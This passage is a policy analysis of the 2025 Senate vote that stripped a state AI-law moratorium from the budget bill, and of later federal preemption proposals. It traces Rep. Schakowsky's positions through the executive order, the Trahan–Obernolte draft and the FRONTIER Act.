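The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1, 2025, after a deal to save a shorter version failed overnight. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had accepted the deal on Sunday and abandoned it on Monday. Schakowsky, a House member, had no vote on the amendment. She has since objected to other proposals to override state laws, but apparently not to the AI bill that Lori Trahan, her ally against the moratorium, later wrote with Jay Obernolte.

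### A condition on broadband money

Ted Cruz's committee released the Senate version on June 5. The House text forbade states to enforce their AI laws. Cruz's text instead used money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays states to extend internet access. It added $500 million for AI infrastructure and let the commerce secretary withhold that money from states that regulated AI during the next ten years, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reported that supporters now called the moratorium a "temporary pause".

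Cruz made the change to get past the Byrd rule. The moratorium now helped determine which states received federal money, so it could survive in the way Weil had described in May. Reason reported that the Senate parliamentarian accepted it after the committee specified that the condition did not cover all $42 billion that Congress had given BEAD in 2021.

The Byrd rule weakened the moratorium but did not remove it. Split evenly among the 50 states, $500 million comes to $10 million each, and a state could have turned down the money and kept enforcing its AI laws. California would have had little reason to accept.

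Opponents still treated the Senate text as much the same ban. In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, listed state and local laws it would block (Cantwell, 2025). They included laws in 17 states, among them Texas and Tennessee, that let consumers opt out of automated profiling, and bans on rent-setting software in Colorado and three cities. She said the moratorium might also reach a 2024 Illinois law that lets people sue over unauthorized AI replicas of themselves. The Senate text would have blocked none of these in a state that declined the money. Her alarm makes more sense if states had to risk their share of the full $42 billion, which few could have afforded to refuse.

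### The five-year deal

Blackburn's main concerns were children and musicians. Tennessee had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024, which protects people's voices from imitation, including by AI. At an online press conference with Cantwell, Blackburn asked people to "think of what would happen to individuals" during ten years without enforcement, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *State Attorneys General Tell Congress*.

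On the last weekend of June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt more state laws. States could have kept enforcing "generally applicable" laws on deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness, provided those laws addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden".

That last phrase could have undone much of the exception. If Tennessee had used the ELVIS Act against a company whose software clones singers' voices, the company could have replied that the law burdens AI disproportionately, because hardly any other technology can clone a voice. Tennessee would have had a good answer, since the deal named laws about voices, but it would have had to risk its grant to test it. The Institute for Law and AI warned that the phrase would produce more lawsuits and fail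 to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Reason that the longer list of exceptions made those laws safer. They probably were safer than under Cruz's first text, but Blackburn could also choose to have no moratorium.

On Monday night, Senator Marsha Blackburn thanked Cruz for trying but said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). With Cantwell, Susan Collins of Maine and Ed Markey of Massachusetts, she offered an amendment to strike the moratorium. The Senate adopted it 99–1 early on Tuesday, during a 27-hour run of votes on amendments. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted no.

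The Senate then passed the budget bill 51–50, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie. The House accepted the Senate's version 218–214 on July 3, with every Democrat, including Schakowsky, voting against it. President Trump signed the bill the next day.

### What brought the moratorium down?

Republican objections were decisive because Democrats and their independent allies held only 47 of the 100 Senate seats and needed four Republicans to reach 51 votes. Blackburn and Collins sponsored the amendment, and Rand Paul of Kentucky had already opposed the moratorium as federal overreach. With those three against him, Cruz would lose if one more Republican defected, which explains why he was willing to cut the moratorium from ten years to five to win Blackburn over.

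State officials seem to have mattered mostly because they influenced Republicans. The opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy. Tennessee's Republican attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, appeared at the press conference with Blackburn and said that a ten-year ban would leave Americans "at the mercy of the judgment of big tech". His appearance is probably the most direct link between a state official and Blackburn, the senator whose decision mattered most. The state officials' objections also made it difficult for Cruz to present the dispute as business against Democratic states.

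But Blackburn had heard from Skrmetti before she accepted the deal, so his objections alone don't explain why she abandoned it a day later. Her statement suggests that the people the exceptions were meant to help did not want them. She mentioned parents working to protect children online and "the creative community in Tennessee". Child-safety advocates and the music industry may well have influenced her decision, although the evidence is mostly her own account of her motives.

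The case that House Democrats influenced the Senate is weaker. They made many of the same arguments in May, but so did state officials, including some Republicans whom Blackburn had more reason to listen to. When a group of House Democrats listed the moratorium's opponents in a November 2025 letter, they named attorneys general, state lawmakers, governors, faith leaders, advocacy groups and child-safety experts, but no House members (Office of Rep. Doris Matsui, 2025).

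No public evidence connects Schakowsky to the Senate's removal of the moratorium, though she could have lobbied senators privately. The accounts of the removal in Inside Privacy, Reason and Route Fifty do not mention her, and the moratorium was already gone when she voted again on the budget bill.

### Why 99–1 is misleading

Markey said the vote "sent a clear message that Congress will not sell out our kids". But if Tillis was the only senator to vote no, Cruz must have voted to strike his own provision, along with every other Republican who had been ready to accept the five-year version two days earlier.

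Cruz had defended the moratorium in a statement shortly before the amendment. He probably voted to remove it because it was about to lose anyway, and a vote to keep it would have made it easy for opponents to attack him over children and deepfakes. Republican leaders were also struggling to find 50 votes for the whole bill, so they had little reason to prolong a fight over one small part. Senators were probably much more evenly divided than the 99–1 vote suggests, and Blackburn had been willing to accept a five-year moratorium.

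Supporters' later words and actions also suggest that few had changed their minds. Brett Guthrie, the House committee chairman, said, "We're still gonna work it", and hoped to get state preemption eventually. A photograph in ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) shows Cruz standing beside Trump in December as Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws.

### Schakowsky's statements after the vote

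In November 2025, supporters tried to revive the moratorium in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. Schakowsky and Trahan were among the 81 House Democrats who signed a November 26 letter, posted on Matsui's website, opposing that attempt and a planned executive order.

The signers called the 99–1 vote a "clear, bipartisan message", which overstates its significance for the reasons above. Their main argument, that Congress should not block state laws when there are "no meaningful federal protections in place", was stronger and close to what Schakowsky had said in May. They also offered to work on federal legislation and praised a California law on the largest AI developers, partly because it could later fit into a national standard. So signing the letter did not commit her to opposing every federal law that overrides the states. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation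 Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the attempt failed.

At a subcommittee hearing on December 2, Schakowsky said the bills under discussion to protect children and teenagers online were "not enough" and called for a comprehensive privacy law. She said that until then, blocking states from protecting children was "a shameless handout to corporations and billionaires".

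She mentioned neither AI nor a particular provision, so she may have meant the children's bills, the defense bill or both. In May she had rejected a pause of any length and, in her spoken remarks, set no conditions. In December, her words "until then" tied her objection to the lack of a federal privacy law, which suggests that passing one could change her answer. That position fits her vote for the 2022 privacy bill better than "zero time" does.

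Trump signed the executive order nine days later. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD money not needed for building networks. This was much the same funding penalty that the Senate had just given up, but Trump imposed it without asking Congress. An executive order can tell federal officials to sue a state or withhold a grant, but it can't cancel a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, made that argument in a December op-ed.

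Schakowsky had opposed the planned order in the November letter, but she seems to have made no separate statement after Trump signed it. In March 2026, Don Beyer of Virginia introduced a bill to repeal the order. GovInfo's *Guaranteeing and Upholding Americans’ Right to Decide Responsible AI Laws and Standards* (2026) lists 33 original cosponsors, and Schakowsky is not among them. Her absence is only weak evidence of her view of the bill, since members often don't cosponsor bills they agree with, and she may have joined later.

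Schakowsky's next major statement on technology came on March 5, 2026, at a committee markup of nine bills. She urged members to vote no because the bills on children's online safety were "still weak" and families deserved more than a "watered-down response". The speech shows that she would rather vote down a weak federal bill than accept it, but she did not mention state laws, so it is little evidence of her views on preemption.

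Schakowsky returned to preemption at a June 3 hearing on the Republican privacy bill, which she attacked for blocking stronger state laws. She also objected that Republicans had left Democrats out of the drafting and that the bill would stop consumers from suing large technology companies. These two complaints distinguish the bill from the 2022 one more clearly than preemption does, because the 2022 bill had support from both parties and let individuals sue.

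### Trahan's three-year preemption

The next day, Trahan and Obernolte released their draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would override some state AI laws for three years. Trahan had earlier opposed the moratorium alongside Schakowsky.

The draft was much narrower than the moratorium. It covered only state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and did not affect laws on how people use or deploy AI. Illinois could have kept its rule against discriminatory hiring software, for example, because that rule applies to employers who use AI. The draft would also have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks and undergo outside audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million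 a day for breaking the safety rules.

Some states would still have lost laws they cared about, including a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office said that California, New York and Illinois safety laws for the most advanced models would be "federalized", but Roll Call pointed out that the draft made no distinction between that and preemption. The Illinois version, which legislators had just passed almost unanimously, required an independent auditor to check whether developers followed their own safety policies.

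Many of Trahan's usual allies were unhappy with the draft. Labor unions, consumer advocates and a House Democratic commission rejected it within hours, Tech Times reported. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the current floor on state AI legislation into "a federal ceiling". On June 17, Massachusetts groups including Common Cause asked Trahan to reconsider, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

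Schakowsky does not seem to have taken a public position on the draft, which is a little surprising because Trahan and Obernolte both sit on the subcommittee where she is the senior Democrat. Her earlier statements are consistent with either reluctant support or opposition. "Zero time" would rule out three years as well as ten. But she had accepted preemption before when a bill offered enough federal protection in return, and this one offered audits and penalties that few states had, though not the privacy law she had asked for in December.

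The sponsors then narrowed the preemption. According to Capitol Releases, the same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, after seven weeks of feedback, and Schakowsky was not among them. Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave in place generally applicable laws, protections for minors, and rules for companies that deploy AI.

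On November 19, Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand. In principle, that would remove the objection Schakowsky had raised to the privacy bill in June. But someone would still have to decide which laws are more protective, and the answer would not be obvious if, for instance, a state required one broad audit a year and federal law required two narrow ones.

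As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law overriding state AI laws in general. The FRONTIER Act was still before the Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. Democrats will then control the House, and Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, has asked them for a federal framework on privacy and AI safety, according to CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal* (2026). Schakowsky wanted something similar in May 2025, but she is retiring when the current Congress ends and will not be able to vote on such a framework in the next one.
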